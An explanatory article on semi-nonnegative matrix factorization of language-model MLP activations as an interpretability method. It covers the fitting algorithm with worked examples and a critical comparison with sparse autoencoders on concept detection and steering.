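# Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization of MLP activations: finding interpretable features in language models

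## What the method decomposes and why

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF) approximates a table of numbers by the product of two smaller tables, one of which has no negative entries. It comes from data analysis and is closely related to clustering. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied it to the internal activity of large language models to try to break that activity into pieces a person can understand. Each piece is a weighted group of neurons that tend to be active together, and the factorization also records where in the input text each group was active. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its output from the numbers inside it.

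### Neurons in the MLP layer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers). Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each token separately. Both layers add their output to the token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

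The MLP layer works in two steps. A matrix W_K multiplies the incoming vector h, and a nonlinear function σ then acts on each of the resulting numbers separately. This gives the activations a, one number for each neuron. A second matrix, W_V, maps the activations back to the residual stream:

MLP(h) = W_V σ(W_K h) = W_V a = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_m v_m

Here m is the number of neurons and v_i is the i-th column of W_V, a fixed output vector that belongs to neuron i. Whatever the input, the layer can only add up these fixed vectors in varying amounts, and the activations are the amounts. (The formula leaves out bias terms. Many recent models also multiply each activation by a second number computed from the input, a step known as gating, but the output is still a weighted sum of the same vectors.)

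A label for a single neuron often leaves out much of what the neuron does. Many neurons are strongly active for several concepts with no evident connection, a property known as polysemanticity, and a single concept usually draws on several neurons at once. Some neurons come close to representing one concept. It would be fair to label a neuron "blue", for example, if it were strongly active on tokens about the colour blue and nearly inactive elsewhere, and if turning it up or down moved the model's text toward or away from blue things. A popular explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions and so has to overlap them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose authors include Shafran and Geva, treats this as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that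 have room for every concept.

### Directions and sparse autoencoders

Most researchers have responded by looking at directions instead of neurons, where a direction is a vector φ in the space of activations. Projecting a token's vector onto φ measures how strongly the corresponding concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ while the model runs should push its output toward the concept. On this view, a token's vector h is roughly a sum α_1 φ_1 + α_2 φ_2 + …, where each φ is a feature and each α its strength. Researchers have successfully steered models along single directions, but they have also found representations that need several dimensions or are not linear. Barez and colleagues regard this view as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. SNMF relies on the same approximation.

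The usual tool for finding such directions without labelled examples is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations. Its encoder turns h into a long list of nonnegative strengths, c = ReLU(W_in h + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Its decoder multiplies c by a matrix W_out, and the columns of W_out are the learned dictionary of directions. Training minimizes

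‖h − W_out c‖² + λ(c_1 + c_2 + …)

The squared term favors accurate reconstruction, and the penalty, weighted by λ, pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few dictionary entries account for any given token. Engineers usually hold the columns of W_out at unit length, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to match, without making the strengths any sparser. Other designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest strengths. Large SAEs of both sorts are public, including Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

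Shafran and colleagues make three criticisms of SAEs, and the support for them is uneven. One is that SAE features often do poorly in causal tests, in which a researcher changes a feature inside the model and checks whether the output changes accordingly. They cite four evaluations that support this, at least two of them co-written by Geiger, and one study that supports the opposite conclusion. Much of this evidence compares SAEs with supervised methods, which start from labelled examples of the concept they are looking for. Because supervised methods have this extra information, the comparisons don't show whether another unsupervised method would do better than SAEs, so Shafran and colleagues ran their own comparison.

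They also object that an SAE can learn directions the model doesn't use. Instability is a symptom of this. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, though common and clear-cut features tend to recur. SNMF may also be unstable, since its basic form starts from random numbers too.

The remaining complaint, which applies to the best-known SAEs but not to all of them, is that SAE features are not tied to particular mechanisms in the model. A direction learned from the residual stream or from an MLP layer's output doesn't show which neurons produced it. But an SAE trained on neuron activations gives each direction one weight per neuron, and Shafran and colleagues trained some SAEs of this kind as a baseline.

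### From nonnegative to semi-nonnegative factorization

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a matrix without negative entries by the product of two smaller matrices, also without negative entries. If each column of the original matrix holds the pixels of one photograph of a face, the first factor contains a small set of basis images, and the second gives the amounts in which to mix them for each photograph. Because the basis images can only be added, none can cancel part of another, so the fit favours pieces that many faces share, such as eyes and noses. Principal component analysis, which permits both signs, tends to give ghostly whole faces that combine into a real one only with much cancellation. NMF can also place an ambiguous word in more than one group. From the word counts of encyclopedia articles, it can group "lead" with "copper" and "steel" and also with "person"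 and "law", much as one neuron may represent several concepts.

In *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2008 draft, published in 2010), Ding, Li and Jordan relaxed nonnegative matrix factorization so that only the mixing amounts must be nonnegative, while the data and the basis vectors may have any sign. They started from K-means clustering, which assigns each data point to one of k clusters and represents it by the cluster's average. K-means can be written as a factorization X ≈ FGᵀ, where the columns of F are the cluster averages and each row of G has a single 1 in the position of that data point's cluster and zeros elsewhere. Semi-nonnegative factorization lets G hold any nonnegative numbers, so a data point can belong to several clusters to different degrees.

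Requiring the amounts of each basis vector to be nonnegative can add little error. Ding and colleagues fitted two basis vectors to a small table of five rows and seven columns and got an error of 0.27944. The singular value decomposition, which gives the best possible fit with two basis vectors, got 0.27940. The amounts also grouped the columns the same way K-means did, but the basis vectors were far from the cluster averages, so a feature found this way need not resemble the average of the data points it describes.

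The method uses semi-nonnegative factorization because MLP activations can be negative. In many current models, the function σ lets some negative values through, and gating can reverse a sign. Ordinary NMF would require shifting or clipping the data first, and Barez and colleagues warn that this may distort the structure of the activations.

### The three matrices

To apply SNMF, one runs a collection of text through the model, picks an MLP layer, and writes down the activation of every neuron at every token. With d_a neurons and n tokens this gives a matrix A, which the method approximates by a product:

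A ≈ ZY

| Matrix | Shape | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A | d_a × n | the activation of each neuron (row) at each token (column) |
| Z, the feature matrix | d_a × k | one MLP feature per column, as a list of neuron weights of either sign |
| Y, the coefficient matrix | k × n, no negative entries | how strongly each feature (row) is present at each token (column) |

The researcher chooses k, the number of features, before fitting. The fitting procedure sets all but the largest weights in each column of Z to zero, so each feature involves few neurons. Sparsity in an SAE instead limits how many features are active at a token, without limiting how many neurons each feature uses.

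In an invented example with three neurons, a "day of the week" feature has the neuron weights (2, 1, 0) and a "weekend" feature has the weights (0, 1, −1). The token "Monday", with coefficients 1 and 0 for these features, has activations (2, 1, 0). "Saturday", with coefficients 1 and 2, has activations (2, 3, −2). The middle neuron is part of both features, so it would look polysemantic if examined alone.

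SNMF's coefficients cannot be negative, but its neuron weights can, so the contributions of different features can again cancel. If the "day" feature in the same example had given the third neuron a weight of 2, the two contributions would have cancelled on "Saturday" and the neuron would have been inactive there, although both features use it. Shafran and colleagues say that SNMF keeps the interpretability of NMF while dropping the constraint on the features. However, the argument that purely additive parts are interpretable only partly applies to SNMF, so experiments have to show whether its features are readable.

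The factorization is also not unique. The activations stay exactly the same if we replace the "day" feature with (2, 0, 1), keep the "weekend" feature, and give "Monday" the coefficients 1 and 1 and "Saturday" the coefficients 1 and 3. Both versions use two neurons per feature, so limiting the number of neurons would not favor either one. A close fit to A is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses these features, and the main evidence has to come from how they behave on new text and under intervention.

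Multiplying a column of Z by the layer's output matrix turns the neuron group into a direction in the residual stream:

f = W_V z

For the "day" feature, the direction f is 2v_1 + v_2, the sum of its neurons' output vectors weighted by their values in the feature. Because the map W_V is linear, applying it to both sides of A ≈ ZY gives W_V A ≈ (W_V Z)Y. The layer's output at each token is therefore roughly a sum of the feature directions, weighted by the same coefficients in Y. A researcher can then add f to the residual stream and see what text the model generates.

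SNMF is supposed to meet the complaint about stray directions by making every f a combination of vectors that the model already has. However, an MLP layer has far more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so its output vectors can normally combine into any direction. In practice, the features are restricted because each uses few neurons and because the fit favours neurons that were active together on real text.

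### What SNMF adds, and what it gives up

The method's clearest advantage over the public SAEs is that it identifies the neurons that make up each feature. Researchers can look up these neurons, check which other features share them, and amplify or silence them in the model. An SAE trained on neuron activations offers something similar, but its standard objective doesn't favor features with few neurons.

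Shafran and colleagues also call it a fundamental advantage that Y shows which tokens contributed to the creation of a feature. Sorting a row of Y gives the passages where that feature was strongest, which can then be used to label it. The advantage is narrower than "fundamental" suggests, because an SAE's encoder also gives feature strengths for every token. SNMF is distinctive in fitting the coefficients and the features together. Before small weights are set to zero, each column of Z is a weighted combination of the token activations in A, with weights computed from Y.

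SNMF has no encoder, so it has to solve for new coefficients for each new sentence, whereas a trained SAE processes the sentence in one quick pass. Barez and colleagues note that classical dictionary methods scale badly to modern language models for this reason. Shafran and colleagues kept k, the number of features, below 500, while researchers using SAEs have extracted millions. Barez and colleagues judge SNMF competitive with SAEs in small evaluations but note that there are still few systematic comparisons at large scale.

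### Forerunners and publication

Researchers were already factorizing transformers' vectors before 2025. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) fitted one dictionary to the token vectors from all twelve layers of BERT, an early language model from Google. The method is close to SNMF because it required the coefficients to be sparse and nonnegative but let the dictionary entries take either sign. One entry picked out "left" in the sense of departing. It did not separate this sense from the others in the input layer, but by layer 4 a classifier that used only the entry's strength could tell the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to tag parts of speech scored 96.3%. The result is striking for a single number, although it concerns one word and one chosen entry. Other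 entries picked out runs of adjectives, or measurements with a conversion in brackets.

Every entry in the dictionary of Yun and colleagues is a concrete direction in activation space, so Shafran and colleagues undersell early work of this kind when they write that it gave insight without finding such directions. Their own work differs because they decompose neuron activations, where each weight belongs to an identifiable part of the model, and test whether the features change the text the model generates.

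In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) applied SNMF to image-captioning models. For one word at a time, such as "dog", they collected the residual-stream vector at the point where the model produced that word for each of many pictures, then factored the resulting matrix into 20 concepts. They could not use ordinary NMF because the vectors contain negative numbers. For each concept, they showed the five pictures where it was strongest and the words that the model's output matrix linked to it. They applied a sparsity penalty to the coefficients so that few concepts describe any one picture, whereas Shafran and colleagues impose sparsity on the neuron weights.

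Shafran, Geiger and Geva released their preprint in June 2025. They presented the work in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in San Diego, under the new title *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026). The abstract makes the same claims as before, but the title now emphasizes the neuron groups over the factorization that finds them.

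## Fitting the factorization

Fitting SNMF means finding the Z and Y that minimize the squared error ‖A − ZY‖² while keeping every entry of Y nonnegative. No formula gives the best pair directly, so the algorithm alternates between two updates. It solves for Z with Y fixed, which is ordinary linear regression, then uses a simple rule to improve Y a little with Z fixed. Shafran and colleagues took both updates from Ding, Li and Jordan and added a step that removes small neuron weights.

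### Collecting the activations

The main experiments used a small dataset of 200 sentences. Shafran and colleagues drew 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. The prompt listed the sentences already written, to discourage repeats. The team ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, and factorized each layer's activations separately. At ordinary sentence lengths, A has only a few thousand columns.

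The experiments used 100, 200, 300 and 400 for k, the number of features. The smallest value is five times the number of initial concepts, and the largest is twice the number of sentences. The additional features capture other recurring patterns in the text. One feature in Llama, for example, responded to the word "resonate". Detection scores, which compare a feature's response to texts about its concept with its response to neutral texts, generally rose with k, but they fell in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, possibly because k had exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in that layer. There is no rule for choosing k in advance, so it makes sense to fit several values.

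The MLP layers in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 are gated, so a neuron's activation could mean either the output of σ or the product of that output and a second number computed from the input. Shafran and colleagues mention gating only in a footnote and don't specify which they recorded, but their equations define the activations as the vector that W_V multiplies, which is the product. The product is also the only choice for which f = W_V z describes what a neuron group adds to the residual stream. Code that recorded the output of σ instead would still run and produce features, so anyone using the released code should check where it reads the activations.

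### The updates

The random start draws the entries of Y uniformly between 0 and 1 and the entries of Z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. These are the settings in the paper's appendix. The main text swaps them, which cannot be right, because about half the entries of Y would then be negative. The starting values of Z matter less, and they have no effect at all if the first step is to update Z:

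Z ← A Yᵀ (Y Yᵀ + λI)⁻¹

For each neuron, this regression predicts the activation at every token from that token's k coefficients. I is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ keeps the inverse stable when two features have nearly proportional coefficients or a feature's coefficients have all fallen to zero.

The second step updates Y:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋ Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊ Y) )

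The multiplication ⊙, the division and the square root are all elementwise. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X and sets the others to zero, while [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries and sets the others to zero. Everything under the square root is therefore nonnegative, so coefficients that start nonnegative stay nonnegative.

The rule works because the numerator minus the denominator equals ZᵀA − ZᵀZY, which points in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If increasing a coefficient would reduce the error, the numerator is larger than the denominator and the coefficient grows. If decreasing it would reduce the error, the coefficient shrinks, and if the two are equal, it doesn't change. A coefficient of exactly zero stays at zero because the rule only multiplies. K-means clustering gives a starting matrix of zeros and ones, so Ding and colleagues add 0.2 to every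 entry.

The winner-take-all step then keeps only the p percent of weights in each column of Z with the largest absolute values. According to the appendix, this happens at every training step, which lets the coefficients adapt to the shortened features. The main text could be read as doing it only once, after fitting.

Finally, the algorithm rescales the factors to keep them in a stable range. It divides each row of Y by its length and multiplies the matching column of Z by that length, so ZY doesn't change. The appendix describes this as normalizing the columns of Y, but Y is k × n, so its columns correspond to tokens, and normalizing them would change ZY. The slip probably comes from Ding and colleagues' notation, in which the nonnegative factor is transposed.

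Rescaling also affects how to interpret the coefficients in Y. A feature present at a single token gets a coefficient of 1 there, while a feature equally present at 100 tokens gets 0.1 at each. Comparing two features at the same token therefore requires first multiplying each coefficient by the length of that feature's column in Z.

Ding and colleagues proved that their two updates never increase the error. The winner-take-all step has no such guarantee, so the error can rise between iterations. Shafran and colleagues report how many iterations their fits took to converge but not the stopping rule.

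### A worked example

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and two features with weights (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 3) account for its activity on three tokens. The first feature has coefficients 1, 0 and 2 on the three tokens, and the second has 0, 1 and 1. The third token's activations are then 2 × (2, 1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, −1, 0, 3) = (4, 1, 0, 3), and the full matrix A is:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
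|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Given A and the correct Y, the first update recovers Z in one step. The rows of Y are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), so Y Yᵀ has rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), and its inverse has rows (1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 5/6). For neuron 1, the row of A Yᵀ is (10, 4). Multiplying it by the inverse gives (2, 0), which are the neuron's weights in the two features. The other neurons work the same way. (This takes λ = 0. A small positive λ would shrink the weights slightly.)

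The update of Y is more gradual. Suppose Z is correct but the third token's coefficients are (1, 1) instead of (2, 1). The matrix ZᵀZ has rows (5, −1) and (−1, 10), and the dot products of the token's activations with the two features are 9 and 8. For the first coefficient, the numerator is 9 + 1 = 10 and the denominator is 5, so the rule multiplies the coefficient by √2. For the second, the numerator is 8 + 1 = 9 and the denominator is 10, so the factor is √0.9. The new coefficients are about (1.41, 0.95), and the squared error for this token falls from 5 to about 1.7.

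The update moved the second coefficient away from its true value, where it had started. The features overlap in neuron 2 with opposite signs, so the best value for one coefficient depends on the other. Another update gives about (1.68, 0.95), and further updates approach (2, 1), where both ratios equal 1.

Now suppose the winner-take-all step keeps only one weight per feature. The features become (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3), and the product ZY reproduces neurons 1 and 4 exactly but gives zero for neuron 2 at every token. The squared error is 3, compared with a sum of squares of 41 in A, so the fit still looks good. But neuron 2 is the only neuron that both features used. The next update of Z would restore its weights, because earlier deletions don't constrain the regression. The final Z therefore has to be the direct output of a winner-take-all step.

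### Sparsity and starting values

Shafran and colleagues used p = 1 for the two larger models, so each feature keeps about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in an MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B and about 92 of the 9,216 in Gemma-2-2B. GPT-2 Small has only 3,072 neurons per layer, so they raised p to 5, which keeps about 154. Groups of this size are still too large to examine neuron by neuron.

With k = 100 and p = 1, the features together have no more nonzero weights than the layer has neurons, so each neuron shared by several features leaves at least one other neuron out of the factorization. The fitted product gives the omitted neurons an activation of zero at every token, regardless of their actual activations.

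Shafran and colleagues tested different values of p and different starting points on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows their results averaged over the layers they tested. The steering score, which ranges from 0 to 2, combines how well a feature pushes generated text toward its concept with how fluent the text remains.

| p | Start | Detection (six layers) | Steering (five layers) | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
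| 1% | random | 1.70 | 0.29 | 3,325 |
| 5% | random | 1.60 | 0.25 | not reported |
| 10% | random | 1.61 | 0.22 | not reported |
| 1% | SVD | 1.69 | 0.27 | 2,474 |
| 1% | K-means | 1.65 | 0.29 | 1,484 |

They conclude that 1 percent is optimal for both detection and steering. The steering results support this, since 1 percent had the highest score in all five layers. The evidence for detection is weaker. Ten percent scored higher than 1 percent in four of the six layers, and 1 percent had the better average mainly because of large leads in layers 0 and 18. Scores also varied widely between features in the same layer. Because 1 percent was the smallest value they tried, even fewer neurons per feature might work as well or better.

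The starting point made little difference to the scores, but starting from K-means took fewer than half as many iterations as starting randomly. The iteration counts vary greatly between layers (the standard deviation for random starts is 2,975) and don't include the work of running K-means itself. Shafran and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then sets any negative coefficients to zero. In early trials it performed about as well as the multiplicative rule, and they suggest it for future versions because it makes adding penalties easier.

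### Coefficients for new text

To get coefficients for a token outside the original dataset, one keeps Z fixed and finds the nonnegative y that minimizes ‖a − Zy‖², where a holds the new token's activations. The multiplicative rule can do this because it updates each token's coefficients separately. The third token's update in the example is this calculation. Parekh and colleagues solved the same problem for each new picture, adding the sparsity penalty from their original fit.

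Taking the dot product of the activations with each feature is quicker, but it doesn't give the coefficients. For the third token in the example, the dot products are 9 and 8, while the coefficients are 2 and 1. Dot products are larger for longer features, and they are also affected by other features that share the same neurons. When Shafran and colleagues tested their features on new sentences, they used cosine similarity, which divides out the lengths but doesn't correct for shared neurons. Their detection scores therefore measure how well the columns of Z match new activations, but don't test whether the coefficients would be accurate on new text.

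### Uniqueness

Reordering or rescaling the features doesn't change what they mean, but mixing them does, and the nonnegativity constraint leaves a lot of room for mixing. For any invertible matrix M, the factors ZM⁻¹ and MY have the same product as Z and Y. If M has no negative entries, MY has none either, so the new pair is also a valid solution. Plain SNMF with two or more features therefore never has a unique solution. In the worked example, replacing the second feature with (−2, −2, 0, 3) and changing the first feature's coefficients to 1, 1 and 3 leaves A unchanged.

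The winner-take-all step rules out many of these alternatives. The replacement feature here uses three neurons, so a limit of two would exclude it. But such a limit doesn't always exclude the alternatives, as the days-of-the-week example showed.

Other constraints can make the solution unique under certain conditions. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) studied a related problem in which an autoencoder with nonnegative hidden activities must reconstruct its data perfectly while keeping its activities and weights small. For data that are mixtures of underlying sources, they derived a necessary and sufficient condition for each active hidden unit to follow just one source. They believe this is the first such condition for any form of semi-nonnegative factorization.

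If the sources enter the mixture along perpendicular directions, the condition requires their joint values to roughly fill a rectangle, so that extreme values of one source occur alongside many values of the others. If the directions overlap, how widely the values must spread also depends on the overlap.

This result doesn't carry over directly to language model features, because Shafran and colleagues limit the number of neurons instead of penalizing activities and weights, and they accept an approximate fit. The theorem also assumes that the data came from such sources, which nobody has shown for MLP activations. Still, the theorem suggests that the choice of text matters. If every sentence about weekends also mentions Saturday, the fit has little basis for separating the two concepts.

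Different sets of features can score equally well on average, so the similar scores from random, SVD and K-means starts don't show that all three found the same features. In *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) compared the features directly. They fitted SNMF to the same activations from DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, from three different random starts, then matched the features between each pair of runs as closely as possible. The matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, so the runs found related but not identical features. Checking that a particular feature reappears from other starting points is worthwhile before drawing conclusions from it.

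### Larger datasets

SNMF is hard to scale because Y has a column for every token. With 100,000 features and a million tokens, Y would have 100 billion entries, or 400 gigabytes at four bytes each. The activations for a million tokens from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B take about another 57 gigabytes. An SAE avoids the problem because its encoder computes the strengths for one batch of tokens at a time, which can be discarded after each training step.

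SNMF could also process the tokens in batches. The update of Z needs only the sums A Yᵀ and Y Yᵀ, which can be accumulated batch by batch, and the update of Y handles each token separately. But the algorithm still has to store or recompute Y between rounds, and it may need thousands of rounds. Shafran and colleagues cite earlier research on factorizing large datasets but leave the engineering to future work, so it is still unclear whether the method works with thousands of features on language models.

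Bağcı and colleagues tried SNMF at a larger scale on vision models, as a baseline for DUNE, their method for splitting a neuron into more specific units that add up exactly to the original. They gave SNMF 6,144 features, eight times the dimension of the DINOv2 layer, and fitted it on 400,000 image-patch tokens. Memory limited the number of tokens because their implementation kept Y for all of them on the graphics card at once. The SAEs could use the full set of about 2.6 million tokens.

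Their version also differed from that of Shafran and colleagues by using projected gradient descent, encouraging sparse coefficients, and not limiting how many neurons a feature could use. The table gives some of the results for DINOv2. R² is the share of variance in the activations that a method reproduces, and accuracy is how well the model classifies images when the reconstruction replaces its activations (84.3% with the original activations). For coherence, three AI judges looked at the images that most strongly activated each of two features from different methods and chose the more coherent set.

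| Method | R² | Accuracy | Similarity between runs | Coherence comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNMF | 57.2% | 78.3% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 47.8% | 77.6% | 13.3% | 35.3% |
| SAE with a fixed number of active features (TopK) | 88.6% | 82.2% | 81.2% | 47.4% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 90.3% | 82.9% | 78.1% | 57.0% |
| DUNE | 100% | 84.3% | 91.7% | 66.9% |

SNMF lost much more information than most of the SAEs but won more coherence comparisons than any other method, including DUNE. On a second vision model, SNMF won 47% of its comparisons, while the TopK SAE won 55%. SNMF's reconstruction was again weaker, with an R² of 67% compared with the TopK SAE's 87%.

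The reconstruction comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how sparse each method was. Bağcı and colleagues set most of the SAEs to use about 20 features per token, but they don't report a figure for SNMF. They chose SNMF's settings by giving equal weight to reconstruction and sparsity, so it may have reconstructed less because it used fewer features. It also had less than a sixth of the data.

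Their speed measurements don't settle how much computation SNMF needs either. For SNMF they timed only the multiplication of Z by placeholder coefficients, not the search for the coefficients, and they warn that this understates the computation needed for new images. They also tested DUNE and several SAEs on small language models, but did not test SNMF on them.

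## Labelling the features and testing them against sparse autoencoders

A fitted feature is an unlabelled list of neuron weights, so a researcher has to propose a concept before testing whether the feature represents it. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini propose the concepts. They then tested whether each feature responds to new text about its concept, and whether adding the feature to the activations of the model being studied makes that model write about the concept. Both tests depend on the label, so a low score can mean either a poor feature or a poor description of a good one.

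### Labels from inputs and outputs

The usual label comes from the feature's row of Y. GPT-4o-mini receives the tokens with the largest coefficients, the words around each token, and the coefficients as importance scores. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore tokens that come after a sharp drop in importance. If the remaining tokens are identical or closely related, the label describes only the tokens. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini looks for a pattern in the surrounding text. Either way, the label must state the most obvious connection in one sentence.

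One feature in layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B, labelled "Historical documentation", was strongest in passages about stone carvings, stories preserved by the ancients and forgotten texts in dusty archives. A feature in layer 12 was strongest in passages about police enacting curfews, programmers establishing a code layout and schools implementing a framework, which share little except that someone puts something in place. The prompt favors labels about particular words, so a label can miss a broader pattern when the top tokens happen to match.

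For steering in later layers, each feature's label is based on its effect on the model's output. The model's unembedding matrix turns the final residual-stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying this matrix to f = W_V z instead shows which tokens the feature promotes and which it suppresses. GPT-4o-mini then writes a description from the most strongly promoted and suppressed tokens.

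The two kinds of label can differ. For example, a feature that is active on the word "New" and promotes "York" and "Zealand" would have an input label about a word and an output label about places. Shafran and colleagues chose between the labels by layer depth because Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found in 2025 that input labels describe features better in early layers and output labels describe them better in later layers.

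### Concept detection

For each label, a language model writes five activating sentences, which express the concept, and five neutral ones, which don't. The researchers run all ten through the model being studied and compute the cosine similarity between the feature and the activations at every token. They keep the highest similarity in each sentence, average these values within each group, and take the log ratio:

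S = log(average for activating sentences / average for neutral sentences)

If the averages are 0.30 and 0.10, their ratio is 3 and the score, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio, is about 1.1. A feature that responds equally to both groups scores 0. Averages of 0.03 and 0.01 would also give 1.1, so the score doesn't measure how strong the response is.

Shafran and colleagues found that more than 75 percent of SNMF features scored above zero across the models and layers. A feature with no connection to its label would do so about half the time, so this is clearly better than chance but leaves a sizeable minority of features that failed an easy test. The averages for Llama varied greatly by layer:

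| Layer | Mean score | Standard deviation | Ratio equivalent to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | 1.55 | 20 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.39 | 5.3 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 2.2 |
| 18 | 2.35 | 1.68 | 10 |
| 25 | 1.89 | 1.72 | 6.6 |
| 31 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1.6 |

Shafran and colleagues suggest that layer 0 does well because its activations have passed through fewer attention layers and so mix fewer concepts. The labels may also contribute, because features in early layers often respond to a particular word, and a sentence written to illustrate that word will nearly always contain it.

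The neutral sentences make the test easier to pass because the prompt requires them to be about a completely unrelated topic and to avoid any words related to the concept. A feature that responds to all animals could therefore pass with the label "dogs", because none of the neutral sentences would mention cats. Adding sentences about neighboring concepts would better test whether the labels are precise.

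SNMF scored about as well as the public SAEs, and sometimes better. These SAEs operate on the MLP layer's output, and their labels came from Neuronpedia, where a language model wrote them from each feature's strongest examples. (The paper's main text attributes these labels to the SAEs trained on neuron activations, but the appendix shows they belong to the public ones.) Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that SNMF may have benefited from better labels, since Y links each feature directly to its strongest passages.

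The cosine measure could also favor SNMF over the public SAEs. SNMF's features in Llama have 14,336 dimensions, one per neuron, while the layer's output has 4,096. Unrelated vectors tend to have smaller cosine similarities when they have more dimensions. For random vectors the difference is a factor of about 1.9, and dividing the neutral average by that much would add 0.6 to the score. Real activations aren't random, so the actual effect could be quite different. The test also doesn't use an SAE's encoder, which has a learned threshold to keep a feature off when it isn't relevant.

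SNMF had a clearer lead over the matched-capacity SAEs, which had 100 dictionary entries and were fitted to the same neuron activations from the same 200 sentences. In this comparison, the dimensions were equal and the labels came from the same prompt.

### Steering

The steering test starts the model with the words "I think that" and adds a multiple of the feature while the model continues the sentence. Features differ in length and influence, so to compare them fairly, Shafran and colleagues chose each multiple by its effect on the output. They set seven target values of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions for the next token move from their usual values. They tried both the feature f and its negative, −f, because some features suppress their concept, and sampled eight continuations for each setting, for a total of 7 × 2 × 8 = 112 per feature.

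GPT-4o-mini grades each continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the concept grade c and the fluency grade f:

2cf / (c + f)

Here f is a grade, not the feature direction. The harmonic mean is low unless both grades are reasonably high. Fluent text unrelated to the concept scores 0, and grades of 0.3 for concept and 1 for fluency give about 0.46. Each feature's score is the result from its best combination of strength and sign. Choosing the best of 14 noisy results raises the scores somewhat, though for every method.

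The test covered five layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It used all 100 SNMF features, all 100 features of each matched-capacity SAE, and 100 randomly chosen features from each public SAE. The supervised baseline was difference-in-means. For each concept found by SNMF or an SAE, the researchers generated 72 sentences that express it and 72 that don't, then subtracted the second group's average token vector from the first's.

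SNMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer. It often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, which did particularly poorly in the early layers. Shafran and colleagues explain that difference-in-means averages over all the tokens in a sentence, many of them unrelated to the concept, and that in early layers attention has not yet spread much of the concept to those tokens. The abstract's claim that SNMF outperforms difference-in-means is stronger than the layer-by-layer results support.

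The absolute scores are low. Out of a possible 2, SNMF's averages in Llama were 0.10 at layer 0, 0.27 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 16, 0.45 at layer 23 and 0.31 at layer 31. Steering at layer 0 often expressed the concept but made the text less fluent, since every later layer processes the altered vector. Scores also varied widely between features in the same layer. At layer 8, the standard deviation was 0.32, larger than the mean. Most SNMF features therefore steer the model only weakly, even where they beat the alternatives, and a user would have to test each one before relying on it.

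### How fair the comparison is

The comparison scored the methods on different concepts. SNMF's features came from sentences written to display 20 concepts clearly. The public SAEs were trained on far more varied text, and a random feature from one of them may be about something obscure or hard to express after "I think that". Shafran and colleagues reply that a fixed list of concepts would not suit unsupervised methods, because these methods discover different features. They also say that they applied the same procedure to each method.

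Using the same procedure for both methods doesn't make their concepts equally easy to steer toward. The researchers built one difference-in-means baseline from SNMF's concepts and another from the SAEs' concepts. If the first scored much higher, SNMF's concepts would probably be easier to steer toward, but the paper's discussion doesn't make this comparison. A more direct test would use the same list of concepts for both methods, choose each method's best feature for each concept using one set of examples, and grade those features on another.

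The matched-capacity SAEs were trained on the same text as SNMF, which is very little for training an encoder and a decoder. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 SAEs, 18 for each layer of each model, with two designs and various learning rates and sparsity settings, and evaluated 2,520 saved checkpoints. Many of the SAEs still had features that were active too often or never active. For Gemma, selecting for sparsity left so many inactive features that the team chose checkpoints only by how well the reconstruction preserved the model's predictions. The first version of the paper said that more tuning could make the small SAEs more competitive. The result is good evidence that SNMF works better on a few thousand tokens, but it is little evidence about how SNMF compares with SAEs trained on more data.

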